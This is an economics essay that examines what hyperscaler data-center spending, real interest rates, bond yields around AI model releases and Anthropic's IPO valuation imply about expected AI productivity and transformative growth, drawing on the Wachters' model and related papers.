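A network can be valuable even if its equipment wears out quickly. Early American rails were made of wood and iron, and some needed replacing in less than five years. Even so, Pereira and colleagues estimate that early railroads earned the economy 15.5 percent a year, assuming they lasted ten years. Timing matters more when equipment wears out quickly, and an AI data center has to find customers almost immediately, whereas a railroad could wait a decade for towns to grow along its route.

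The abandonment of American railroad track is a poor guide for the same reason. The network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and companies later abandoned 63 percent of it. Wachter and Wachter point out that they did so decades after the boom, because of cars and highways. Today's chips will be out of use long before a rival technology could have that effect.

Regulation is another possible difference between railroads and AI. Princeton CITP argues that American law limited how much of the benefit railroad owners could keep, because they had to charge by weight and distance instead of taking a share of a crop's value. AI developers have more freedom to set prices, so they might keep more. But the limits introduced in 1887 took effect only about two decades later, so they can't explain the defaults of the 1870s or 1890s. Competition and excess capacity had already hurt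 railroad investors by then, and could hurt AI developers too.

### AI might speed up its own development

Railroads helped their own construction by carrying iron and workers to the end of the line, but they didn't design better locomotives. AI systems can write software and help with research, including research on AI. This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that growth after an AI boom would look like growth after earlier booms.

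The gains from further railroad investment fell as the network grew. Pereira and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar invested added $8 to $9 to GDP in the early years but only $2 to $3 by the 1850s, since companies had already built many of the most useful lines. If AI improves the methods used to build and run AI, each new round of investment could be worth more than the last, at least for a while. None of the earlier technologies tested that possibility, so their steady growth rates don't support it and are little evidence against it. The case for such rising returns has to rest on evidence about AI research itself.

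Even if the loop worked, the people paying for today's data centers might not profit. Better algorithms could make existing chips more productive, but faster progress in chip design would make those chips obsolete sooner. Investors could lose money, as they did on British railways, even if AI achieved far more than the railways did.

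## What the spending implies about expected returns

Companies that buy hundreds of billions of dollars of data centers presumably expect to earn the money back. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, use this to estimate how productive the companies think AI has become. They assume that companies keep building until one more data center would just earn the required return. Under that assumption, companies that suddenly build much more must think each data center can earn more than before.

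The Wachters calculate that AI productivity has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify what the five largest hyperscalers are spending from 2024 through 2027. This is an estimate of what managers believe, and it assumes they invest for profit.

### The model

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each, output depends on productivity and capital:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

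Y is a year's output, z is productivity and K is the capital stock. Doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26 percent, so each additional data center earns less than the one before.

One more dollar of capital adds (1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) dollars a year to output. Its user cost is r + δ a year, the required return plus depreciation. The Wachters use 15 percent for r and 25 percent for δ in the AI sector, so an extra dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year. Companies stop building when what it earns equals what it costs, which gives the best capital stock:

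K = z × [1 ÷ 3(r + δ)]^(3/2)

The best capital stock is proportional to productivity. If r and δ stay the same, the part in brackets doesn't change when productivity jumps, so it cancels when we divide the new capital stock by the old one. If companies want 2.7 times as much capital, they must think productivity is 2.7 times as high, whether their investors require a return of 10 percent or 20 percent.

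The table follows one such jump, starting from $620 billion of capital.

| | Capital | Yearly output | Yearly earnings from one more dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | $620 billion | $744 billion | 40 cents |
| Just after the jump | $620 billion | $1,440 billion | 77 cents |
| After companies have built more | $1,670 billion | $2,000 billion | 40 cents |

Right after the jump, output from the same equipment is only 1.9 times as high, and it reaches 2.7 times its old level once companies have expanded. The model also has no customers or prices, so "productivity" covers anything that lets a data center earn more, including stronger demand for its output.

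The required return cancels only if it hasn't changed. If it had fallen from 15 to 10 percent, cheaper capital would explain part of the spending, and the productivity factor would be 2.2. If it had risen to 20 percent, the factor would be 3.2. The Wachters think it has risen, if anything. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes how it could fall. Investors temporarily overvalue AI companies, which makes capital cheap and speeds up building. In the paper's model, the extra capital can push the economy into a lasting state with more capital and lower interest rates. Even then, the spending would have started before any gain in productivity justified it.

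### From $2.5 trillion to a factor of 2.7

In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion on capital. The Wachters assume that this spending only replaced equipment as it wore out. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the full stock of equipment was worth $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion.

From 2024 through 2027, the companies' actual and expected spending adds up to $2,452 billion. The Wachters treat it as a response to one jump in productivity before 2024, by a factor f. In their simplified timing, the companies catch up in the first year and then maintain what they have. Total spending is the sum of three amounts:

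- replacing a quarter of the old stock in the first year: $155 billion
- expanding the stock: (f − 1) × $620 billion
- replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the other three years: 3 × 0.25 × f × $620 billion

These add up to $2,452 billion when f is 2.69. Of that, $1,047 billion goes to expansion and $1,250 billion to later replacement, so in this calculation more than half of the money only keeps the stock from shrinking.

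The paper uses forecasts from before June, including $755 billion for 2026. The October forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to about $730 billion. Adding $65 billion for Oracle brings the total to $795 billion, close to the $800 billion that Marcuard Family Office cites as a common estimate. With that figure, the factor becomes 2.73. If, in addition, spending in 2027 is $1.2 trillion, as Goldman Sachs forecast in September, the factor becomes 2.83. Each additional $100 billion adds only about 0.09 to the factor.

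The result is more sensitive to other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the paper's original spending figures for the five companies.

| Change in the calculation | Factor |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| AI assets lose 15 percent of their value a year | 2.2 |
| AI assets lose a third of their value a year | 3.0 |
| xAI and smaller data center companies are included | 2.9 |
| Companies expand gradually, as their spending did | 3.5 |
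| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI | 4.4 |

The 15 percent rate assumes that hardware lasts five years and buildings last twenty. The Wachters calculate the lower factor but keep 2.7 for their GDP estimates, because they regard the jump as a real event that shouldn't depend on accounting conventions. That isn't a strong reason to prefer 2.7, because it comes from the same formula with a different depreciation rate.

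The timing assumption is unrealistic because the companies spent far less in 2024 than they expect to spend in 2027. If we instead subtract a quarter of the stock each year and add that year's spending, the stock grows 3.5-fold, from $620 billion to $2.16 trillion by the end of 2027. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for later catch-up.

The last row assumes that companies kept spending $78 billion a year on warehouses, offices and other things unrelated to AI. Nobody outside the companies knows the true amount. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the level of hyperscaler spending is hard to interpret for this reason and because the companies increasingly lease data centers instead of building them. Most of these corrections raise the factor, so the spending probably implies a factor somewhat higher than 2.7. Readers can try other inputs in the *AI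 transition calculator*, a spreadsheet by Wachter and Wachter.

### How much GDP would grow

In the model, the AI sector produced 3.1 percent of American output before the jump. If the sector grows to 2.7 times its size and the rest of the economy stays the same, total output rises by about 5 percent. This is the only GDP estimate in the paper that follows from the spending through 2027.

The higher estimates come from adding more jumps. The Wachters assume a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold gain in each of 2029 and 2030. The table shows the results, excluding normal economic growth. The figures for the return to capital come from their slides and are before depreciation. That return was $240 billion before the first jump.

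| Further jumps (the paper's name) | Probability | AI share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Yearly return to AI capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $680 billion |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,830 billion |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $4,930 billion |

The paper's introduction gives the largest gain as about 40 percentage points, but its abstract and conclusion give 58. The correct figure is 58. If everything outside AI stays at 96.9 percent of the original economy and makes up 61.3 percent of the new one, the new economy is 96.9 ÷ 61.3, or 1.58, times as large as the original. The 40 may come from confusing the gain with AI's 39 percent share of output.

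The spending data don't support the paper's 50 percent chances. An even chance that an industry will nearly triple its productivity within a year is a very optimistic forecast, and being unsure doesn't justify it. Jessica Wachter explains the choice in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026) by saying that nobody knows what will happen and that a coin flip is the most uncertain thing possible. With the paper's probabilities, the average gain by 2030 is about 26 percent of GDP, compared with about 9 percent if the chance each year were 10 percent.

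Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* recommends basing decisions on the case with no further jumps and treating the other two as unlikely extremes. Jessica Wachter calls that case "pretty pessimistic" and expects the public to be disappointed if it comes true. Even so, a 5 percent gain is about eight times what Acemoglu predicted over ten years.

The 5 percent estimate could be too low or too high. The model leaves out any benefit to companies that use AI, and Jessica Wachter agrees that this makes the GDP estimates too low. But the model also compares the AI companies' worldwide investment with the American economy alone. If half of their AI production were abroad, the gain to American GDP would be closer to 2.6 percent.

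The Wachters use share prices to estimate the chance of another jump in each year after 2030. Companies in the S&P 500 pay dividends of about 1.06 percent of their share price. If investors require a total return of 8 percent a year, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A 4 percent chance each year of a jump of this size would produce that growth. Companies also return money by buying back shares, so this calculation probably overstates the growth investors expect.

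The 7 percent long-term growth rate in the paper's abstract applies to the AI sector. The whole economy would grow that fast only once AI made up nearly all of it. By 2050, AI would on average have added about 30 percent to GDP if there were no further jump in 2029 or 2030, and 231 percent if there were one in both years.

### Interest rates and the return on shares

The paper also estimates how the chance of further jumps would affect interest rates and the *equity premium*, the extra yearly return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. If people expect to be richer later, they save less now, which raises interest rates. But uncertainty about the future also leads them to save more, which offsets part of the rise. The equity premium increases because shares would pay off best after a jump, when people would already be richer and need the money less.

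According to the abstract, the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about 3 points. These figures don't apply to the near future. The paper's detailed results, for investors with moderate aversion to risk, are:

| State of the economy | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| AI at 8% of output | 3.81% | 0.42% |
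| AI at 19% of output | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| AI at 39% of output | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI at nearly all output | 4.16% | 3.53% |

The 3-point increase appears only when AI is nearly the whole economy. If AI reaches 8 percent of output, the equity premium barely changes and the interest rate rises by less than 0.2 points. The changes are more meaningful than the levels, because the Wachters themselves assume an equity premium of 5 percent when they interpret share prices.

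Government bond yields might rise even less than the safe rate in the table. The Wachters estimate that 2 percentage points of extra growth a year would cut American government debt from about 120 percent of GDP to 65 percent over 30 years. Lenders would then worry less about default and might accept a lower yield.

### Managers could be wrong

The Wachters acknowledge that spending shows what managers believe but doesn't prove them right. They cite the fiber-optic boom of the 1990s as a precedent. They write that if the AI gain fails to appear, today's buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

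In the model, investors could earn less than they expected even if AI improved a great deal. If companies built enough for a 2.7-fold gain in productivity but it only doubled, an extra dollar of capital would earn 33 cents a year instead of 40, and the return after depreciation would be 8 percent instead of 15. The return would fall to about 2 percent if productivity rose by 50 percent, and to zero if it rose by a third.

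Jessica Wachter defended managers' record in an interview with The Capitol Forum, saying that the largest companies have generally allocated capital well over the past 20 years and that companies that do it badly shrink or go bankrupt. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, objected that many of the largest companies grew by buying competitors, and that Meta has mostly failed when it spent heavily on new ideas of its own. Success in advertising or online retail is also limited evidence about a project this large, because none of these companies has attempted one like it.

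Productivity statistics don't show the gain yet. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how hard companies work their staff and equipment. It rose only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. If the Wachters' first jump had spread evenly over seven years, AI would have added about half a percentage point a year to this measure. The shortfall is mild evidence against the jump having already happened, but one year of this measure is noisy, and many data centers had not opened yet.

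The companies' earnings will be a more direct test. Jessica Wachter says they have to rise roughly in line with productivity, and that this should happen by 2030. In the case with no further jumps, AI capital has to return $680 billion a year before depreciation. AI customers currently pay perhaps $150 billion a year, and the owners of the data centers receive only part of that. The comparison isn't exact, because the model's AI sector includes everything the five companies did in 2022, such as online retail and advertising.

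### A race can inflate spending

Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion in profit before investment costs. Only one will win, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each does best to spend $16 billion, which buys a 20 percent chance of $100 billion, worth $20 billion on average. Together they spend $80 billion, although one company might have served the same market for $20 billion. Every company has correct beliefs and makes a sensible bet, but someone who inferred the technology's productivity from the $80 billion would greatly overestimate it.

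The Wachters, citing a 1980 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, discuss how companies overspend in a research race where the winner takes everything. Each company invests as if it could win a disproportionate share of the market, so they spend more than would be best for them as a group.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates how far competition pushes AI investment above the efficient level. It models companies competing for a few dominant positions, with inputs drawn from company accounts and published deals. In the model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times where demand responds less to price. Companies also rush to commit money early, often with debt and circular deals, which makes a bust more likely.

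We can put these estimates into the Wachters' formula. If efficient spending from 2024 through 2027 were two-thirds of the actual $2,452 billion, the productivity factor would be 1.9 instead of 2.7. If it were a third, the factor would be 1.2, and most of the boom would disappear. This adjustment is rough, because spending that is wasteful for society can still be profitable for the company that does it.

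The Wachters respond by repeating their calculation for each company, as if each expected to be the only survivor and ignored its rivals.

| Company | Capital spending in 2022 | Total for 2024–2027 | Productivity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 |
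| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 |

Every company's factor is high, which the Wachters take as evidence that the result doesn't depend on adding the companies together. But the factors could still reflect a race, because a company that expected to take its rivals' customers would expand even if its technology hadn't improved, and the formula would count those expected customers as productivity. The differences between companies also partly reflect where they started. Oracle spent so little in 2022 that any serious move into AI data centers would produce a large factor, while Amazon's starting figure includes many warehouses.

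Some executives don't seem to expect a single winner. Fortune (2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying "every model is substitutable", and reports that Amazon's Andy Jassy expects at least half a dozen comparably good models. Both run cloud businesses that benefit if customers can choose among many models, so they have a reason to say this. If they mean it, they aren't building in the hope that one model will take the whole market, though they could still be racing for cloud customers.

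Companies that don't react to rivals' moves would tend to invest too little, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. The model in the Bank for International Settlements paper includes such reactions, so its estimate depends on how strong they really are.

### Spending to avoid a loss

A company may also invest to protect a business it already has. For example, a search company that earns $100 billion a year might expect to lose customers and earn only $60 billion if it doesn't add AI. With $80 billion of new data centers, it could keep all its customers. At the Wachters' 40 percent, the data centers would cost $32 billion a year, leaving the company with $68 billion. That is more than it would earn without them, so it should build them, even though it will earn about a third less than it does today.

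This company's $80 billion investment shows only that it expects to be better off than if it hadn't invested. Its total revenue might never rise, even if its managers are right about everything. In the Wachters' formula, however, the spending counts as evidence of higher productivity.

Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, thinks spending is so high mainly because a large company that falls behind in AI may not survive, while one that overinvests only loses money. Each company therefore has a reason to spend heavily whatever the others do, even if all of them would be better off spending less. Goswami compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

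Wang and Chen agree that cloud companies' spending is partly defensive, because they could otherwise lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. They point out that such spending still destroys value if the new data centers earn little. Brightman (2026), of the asset manager Research Affiliates, draws a similar conclusion from earlier booms, in which companies kept their competitive positions without creating value for investors.

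The same logic could apply to AGI itself. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which companies may keep racing to build AGI even when its expected value is negative, because a company that stopped would still face the harm if a rival built a dangerous system. High spending on AGI would then not be evidence that the companies wanted it to exist.

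The Wachters state that their results depend on companies not destroying value overall. Jessica Wachter conceded to The Capitol Forum that companies investing without thought for future returns would be a problem for the estimate. Defensive investment is a harder problem because it can be rational and well planned. To separate it from expansion, we would need to know what companies expect to earn if they don't build, and they don't publish those forecasts.

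### Reasons the estimate could be too low

Companies might also spend less than their beliefs about AI would justify. A company with market power can keep prices high by building less. Managers may avoid risky projects that could cost them their jobs, or prefer to keep doing what they already do. If companies now hold 20 percent less capital than would be best for competitive investors, the true productivity factor is about 3.4 instead of 2.7.

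But restraint raises the estimate only if it has increased. If companies already held back by 20 percent in 2022, the effect cancels out, just as the required return does. Jessica Wachter doesn't see much restraint now. She describes the companies as "viciously competing" and reads the surge in spending as a sign that they aren't behaving like monopolists. When Downey suggested that they might be spending now to become monopolists later, she agreed that each company might expect to win.

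Shortages are a clearer reason for a higher estimate. If companies can't get enough chips or electricity, they are building less than they want to, and their spending understates the returns they expect. Windfall Trust therefore thinks the estimate may be a conservative lower bound, unless companies are overbuilding or racing each other.

A listener to the call with Jessica Wachter raised the further possibility that companies expect the government to rescue them if their investments fail. A smaller gain in productivity could then justify the same spending. The model doesn't include bailouts, and Wachter said a bailout would be "ridiculous".

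### A lucrative product or transformative AI

A 2.7-fold gain in one industry would be extremely profitable for some companies but fairly ordinary for the economy. Spread over seven years, an extra 5 percent of GDP is less than 0.8 percentage points of additional growth a year. Jessica Wachter compares this to the information technology boom of the 1990s. She also says it isn't unusual for a publicly traded company to triple its productivity, although it would be unusual for so many large ones to do so at once.

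Transformative AI would require much more. The AI sector would have to become about 33 times as large to double GDP if the rest of the economy stayed the same. One further jump would only about double the economy's normal growth rate through 2030. Two would nearly quadruple it, which could count as transformative if it lasted.

The Wachters make a similar comparison with Dario Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They interpret it as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times what their AI sector produces after the first jump, so reaching it would take roughly three more jumps of the same size. The spending through 2027 requires only the first jump, which they assume has already happened.

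But this doesn't show that managers reject Amodei's prediction. In the model, companies build for higher productivity only after it arrives, though they allow for a possible jump in the coming year. Real companies may also be unable to build faster. The Wachters assume that nobody was investing from 2024 through 2027 in the hope of another jump, which is hard to believe of companies whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic.

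If we drop that assumption, the same spending fits very different beliefs. If companies thought AI productivity had already jumped and saw an even chance of another jump of the same size in the coming year, the first jump would only have to be 1.9-fold. At the extreme, the model's formula implies that companies would want the same 2.7 times as much capital if AI productivity hadn't improved at all but they saw a 10 percent chance of a 33-fold jump within a year.

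That jump would be large enough to double GDP, so we can't infer from total spending whether managers are sure of a very good business or see a modest chance of transformative AI. The calculation assumes that companies could sell unneeded chips at full value if the jump didn't come. Since they couldn't, the chance or the payoff would have to be larger to justify the spending. We might learn more from which projects managers choose, because a company betting on a sudden jump has more reason to put computing power into research, while one expecting steady sales has more reason to build for its current paying customers.

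## What asset prices say investors expect

Managers at a handful of companies decide how much to spend on data centers, while millions of people and institutions set the prices of bonds and shares. If many of these investors expected AI to transform the economy within a few decades, they would save and borrow differently now, which would change the prices even of assets that have nothing to do with AI. The best-known argument of this kind is about *real interest rates*, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

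### Why real interest rates should rise

People who expect to be ten times richer in 2040 have little reason to save for that year, and people who expect to be dead by then have even less. If many people hold either belief, they save less, and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) conclude in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives, whether investors expect it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

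In the simplest version of their model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

- ρ is impatience. It includes the yearly chance of extinction, since nobody saves for a year they won't live to see.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption.
- σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. If σ is high, a little extra interest is enough to make them wait.
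- Var is the variance of growth. People who are unsure about the future save more in case it goes badly, which lowers the rate.

With ρ at 1 percent, σ at 1 and growth of 1 percent a year, the rate is 2 percent if we ignore uncertainty. That is close to the current level in rich countries. If people expected growth of 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31 percent. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, so the same growth could imply anything from 16 to 151 percent. Uncertainty would lower these rates, by 2 percentage points if σ is 1 and growth has a standard deviation of 20 points.

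Expected growth may not raise interest rates. If people care only about having more than their neighbors, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. People would also have a reason to save now if AI keeps producing new things worth buying, such as an expensive drug that adds ten years of life. In both cases, fear of extinction would still raise rates.

Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues blame poor measurement, because most of those studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation. They instead used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates on these bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They also used professional forecasts for 89 countries and corrected for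 the risk of government default. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and rose when forecasters raised their forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds this relationship for medium-term rates.

This is reasonable evidence about ordinary growth. But the British bond data, which go back furthest, cover fewer than two separate 20-year periods, and no country in the sample has grown by close to 30 percent a year for a decade. The argument about transformative AI therefore depends mostly on theory.

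### What current rates can rule out

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong about it.

Real rates have since become less unusual. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about −1.1 percent in mid-2021 to 1.9 percent in April 2026, according to State Street. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin puts the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent at the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He considers that within the historical range and far below what he would expect if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe about AI.

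A modest chance of transformative AI would be hard to detect in these rates, though. Suppose the economy normally grows 1 percent a year and the real rate is 2 percent, as in the example above. Investors think that after 20 years growth might jump to 30 percent a year and stay there. The formula's logic then gives these rates for a bond that pays out in 30 years:

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real rate |
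|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because people value the bond mainly for the futures in which they will need the money. A 10 percent chance of a jump makes the bond useless in one future out of ten, which lowers its price by slightly less than a tenth. Spread over 30 years, that adds only a third of a percentage point to the annual rate. A 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years would have nearly the same effect.

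Halperin's 2.75 percent would fit a 21 percent chance of the jump if the normal rate is 2 percent, and an 8 percent chance if it is 2.5 percent. Current rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth within 20 years, but economists know the normal rate too imprecisely to tell from current rates whether investors see a negligible chance or one in five. Halperin similarly thinks rates rule out growth of 30 percent on a short horizon, but says growth of 5 percent would be hard to infer from them.

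AI may also have little to do with the rise in interest rates since 2021. Halperin attributes it mainly to central banks' fight against inflation, although he thinks AI companies' borrowing probably adds to it. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that data center construction pushes rates up, but weaker housing investment is offsetting that for now. The Wachters' model implies a rise of less than 0.2 percentage points if AI reaches 8 percent of output, which would be easy to miss among these other influences.

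In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI explains the rise in the long-run real interest rate by adding up how much four estimates of it moved in the three-day periods around AI news. Such estimates have risen by roughly 1 percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise and news about monetary policy for none of it, and the economists call the rise a puzzle.

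### Bond yields fell when developers released new models

Andrews and Farboodi found the same pattern around individual model releases. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They studied the *yield* on US government bonds, the yearly return from buying a bond now and holding it until it pays out. When investors bid up a bond's price, its yield falls.

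Around the average model release, bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they were still lower about six weeks later. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a 20-year bond by about 2 percent if the bond makes a single payment at the end. Most of the decline began in the two or three weeks before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

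More than half of the releases came in 2025, so the weeks around one often overlapped with the weeks around another. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that allows for several releases affecting yields on the same day. To find out how often such a large change would happen by chance, they ran two main tests:

- **Random dates.** They replaced the release dates with random ones, keeping the same number in each year, and repeated this 5,000 times.
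- **Shifted yields.** They kept the dates but moved the whole series of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days.

They also used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. The table gives the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many kinds of bonds at once.

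| Releases | Test | Three weeks before to three weeks after | Six weeks before to six weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 4% | 13% |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 8% | 15% |
| 17 with good news | Random dates | 0.7% | 4% |
| 17 with good news | Shifted yields | 3% | 12% |
| 13 with bad news | Random dates | 98% | 74% |
| 13 with bad news | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

The evidence of an effect is fairly strong for good-news releases over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one, when more unrelated events affect yields. Bad-news releases show no sign of an effect. In a further test, yields over the shorter period tended to fall most when the forecast moved forward most, but this relationship disappeared over the longer period.

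With so few releases, one coincidence could distort the result. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1, and a banking crisis can lower yields by itself. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results when they left out any single date, but the good-news result became statistically insignificant when they left out certain pairs or trios of dates. For longer-term bonds, the falls in yields after good news remained significant when Andrews and Farboodi accounted for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

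The asset manager PIMCO used a simpler method and found a change in the same direction. It added up the changes in a long-term real rate on 43 days when developers released significant models. From January 2023 on, the rate fell by about 1 percentage point on those days combined and rose by about 2 points on all other days, for a net rise of about 1 point.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

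Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's abstract, which also found falling yields for releases in 2023 and 2024. The blog post answers its title question "No", while the 2026 version of the paper concludes that investors take the possibility seriously. Falling yields are consistent with both answers because several very different beliefs could produce them.

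Under the standard formula, investors might have lowered their growth expectations, though that would be a strange response to faster progress in AI. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to reduce expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases.

Another possibility is that investors became less worried about extinction, or less hopeful about a world so rich that money no longer matters. The yearly probability of such an outcome would have had to fall by 2.93 percentage points over the 30 releases. It must then have started at 2.93 percent or more, which would mean at least a 59 percent chance within 30 years if it stayed constant. Bond investors probably did not believe this before ChatGPT came out.

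There is also direct evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both become worthless in an extreme outcome, so a change in its probability alone shouldn't affect their relative price. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the relative price did change for long-term bonds.

A third explanation depends on who gains from AI. The economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AI enriches owners of risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving determines the safe interest rate become poorer or less secure. Those people save more, so the safe rate falls even as the economy booms. In his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe rate drops to nearly zero. Caballero's model has a related effect that doesn't require anyone to become poorer.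 Wealthy people save a larger share of their money, so total saving rises if most of AI's gains go to them. PIMCO suggests that workers who fear losing their jobs might also save more.

Finally, faster growth might make US government debt safer, which would lower its yield. PIMCO estimates that about half the fall in long-term yields around releases came from a smaller *term premium*, the extra return investors want for locking up money for years. That would fit this explanation, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default.

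Economists can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because all of them predict lower yields after good news. They would also need to know who bought the bonds and what those buyers expected to happen to their own incomes. The Metaculus forecasts don't help, since they are about when general AI will arrive and not about who will benefit.

None of the explanations clearly accounts for the response to bad news, either. If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but it didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news wasn't really bad. Around the bad-news releases, a separate Metaculus forecast of the chance of human-level AI by 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news ones.

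The absence of very high interest rates is therefore less reassuring to anyone hoping for an early warning. Investors might expect little from AI, or they might expect a great deal but think most of the gains will go to others.

### Why share prices are harder to interpret

Faster growth should raise companies' profits, but it should also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Either effect can be larger. If investors require a return of 8 percent, a share that will pay a dividend of $4 next year, growing 4 percent a year after that, is worth $4 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or $100.

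Now suppose AI raises expected growth to 6 percent, both for the dividend and for the economy. By the formula for interest rates, the required return rises by 2 points divided by σ:

| σ | New required return | New share price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | $133 |
| 1 | 10% | $100 |
| 0.5 | 12% | $67 |

The same good news can therefore raise the share price, lower it or leave it unchanged. Extinction risk lowers share prices but raises interest rates. *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* uses data from many countries and finds that a change in interest rates is fully reflected in share values only when it comes from a change in how heavily investors discount the future. Interest rate changes that come from growth or risk have little effect on share values, or the opposite effect.

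Bond yields moved consistently around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, but the S&P 500 index of large American companies and Nvidia's shares did not. We can learn more from a single company's share price by working out how much the company would have to sell to justify it.

### Working backward from Anthropic's share price

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. This was the largest initial amount raised in any such offering. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in June, but its total reached $85.7 billion after the banks running the sale bought additional shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that they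 opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the same closing price, probably because the sources count different shares. According to Inquisitr, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price on a *fully diluted* basis, which includes shares that staff and investors have a right to receive later. At $97.17, the same shares are worth about $1.75 trillion. The larger figure is better here because those future shareholders will also own part of the profits.

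Suppose investors want 15 percent a year and plan to sell in five years, when Anthropic has matured into a company worth 25 times its yearly profit:

1. The company must be worth $1.75 trillion × 1.15⁵, or about $3.5 trillion.
2. At 25 times earnings, it needs a yearly profit of about $141 billion.
3. If it keeps 30 percent of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $470 billion a year.
4. Its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, so revenue has to grow about 42 percent a year.

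Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumptions | Revenue needed in five years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $470 billion | 42% |
| Investors want 10% a year | $380 billion | 36% |
| Investors want 20% a year | $580 billion | 48% |
| Profit is 20% of revenue | $700 billion | 54% |
| The company is worth 15 times earnings | $780 billion | 57% |

These figures assume that Anthropic issues no new shares. If it increased its share count by 3 percent a year to pay its staff, the required revenue in the first row would rise to about $540 billion.

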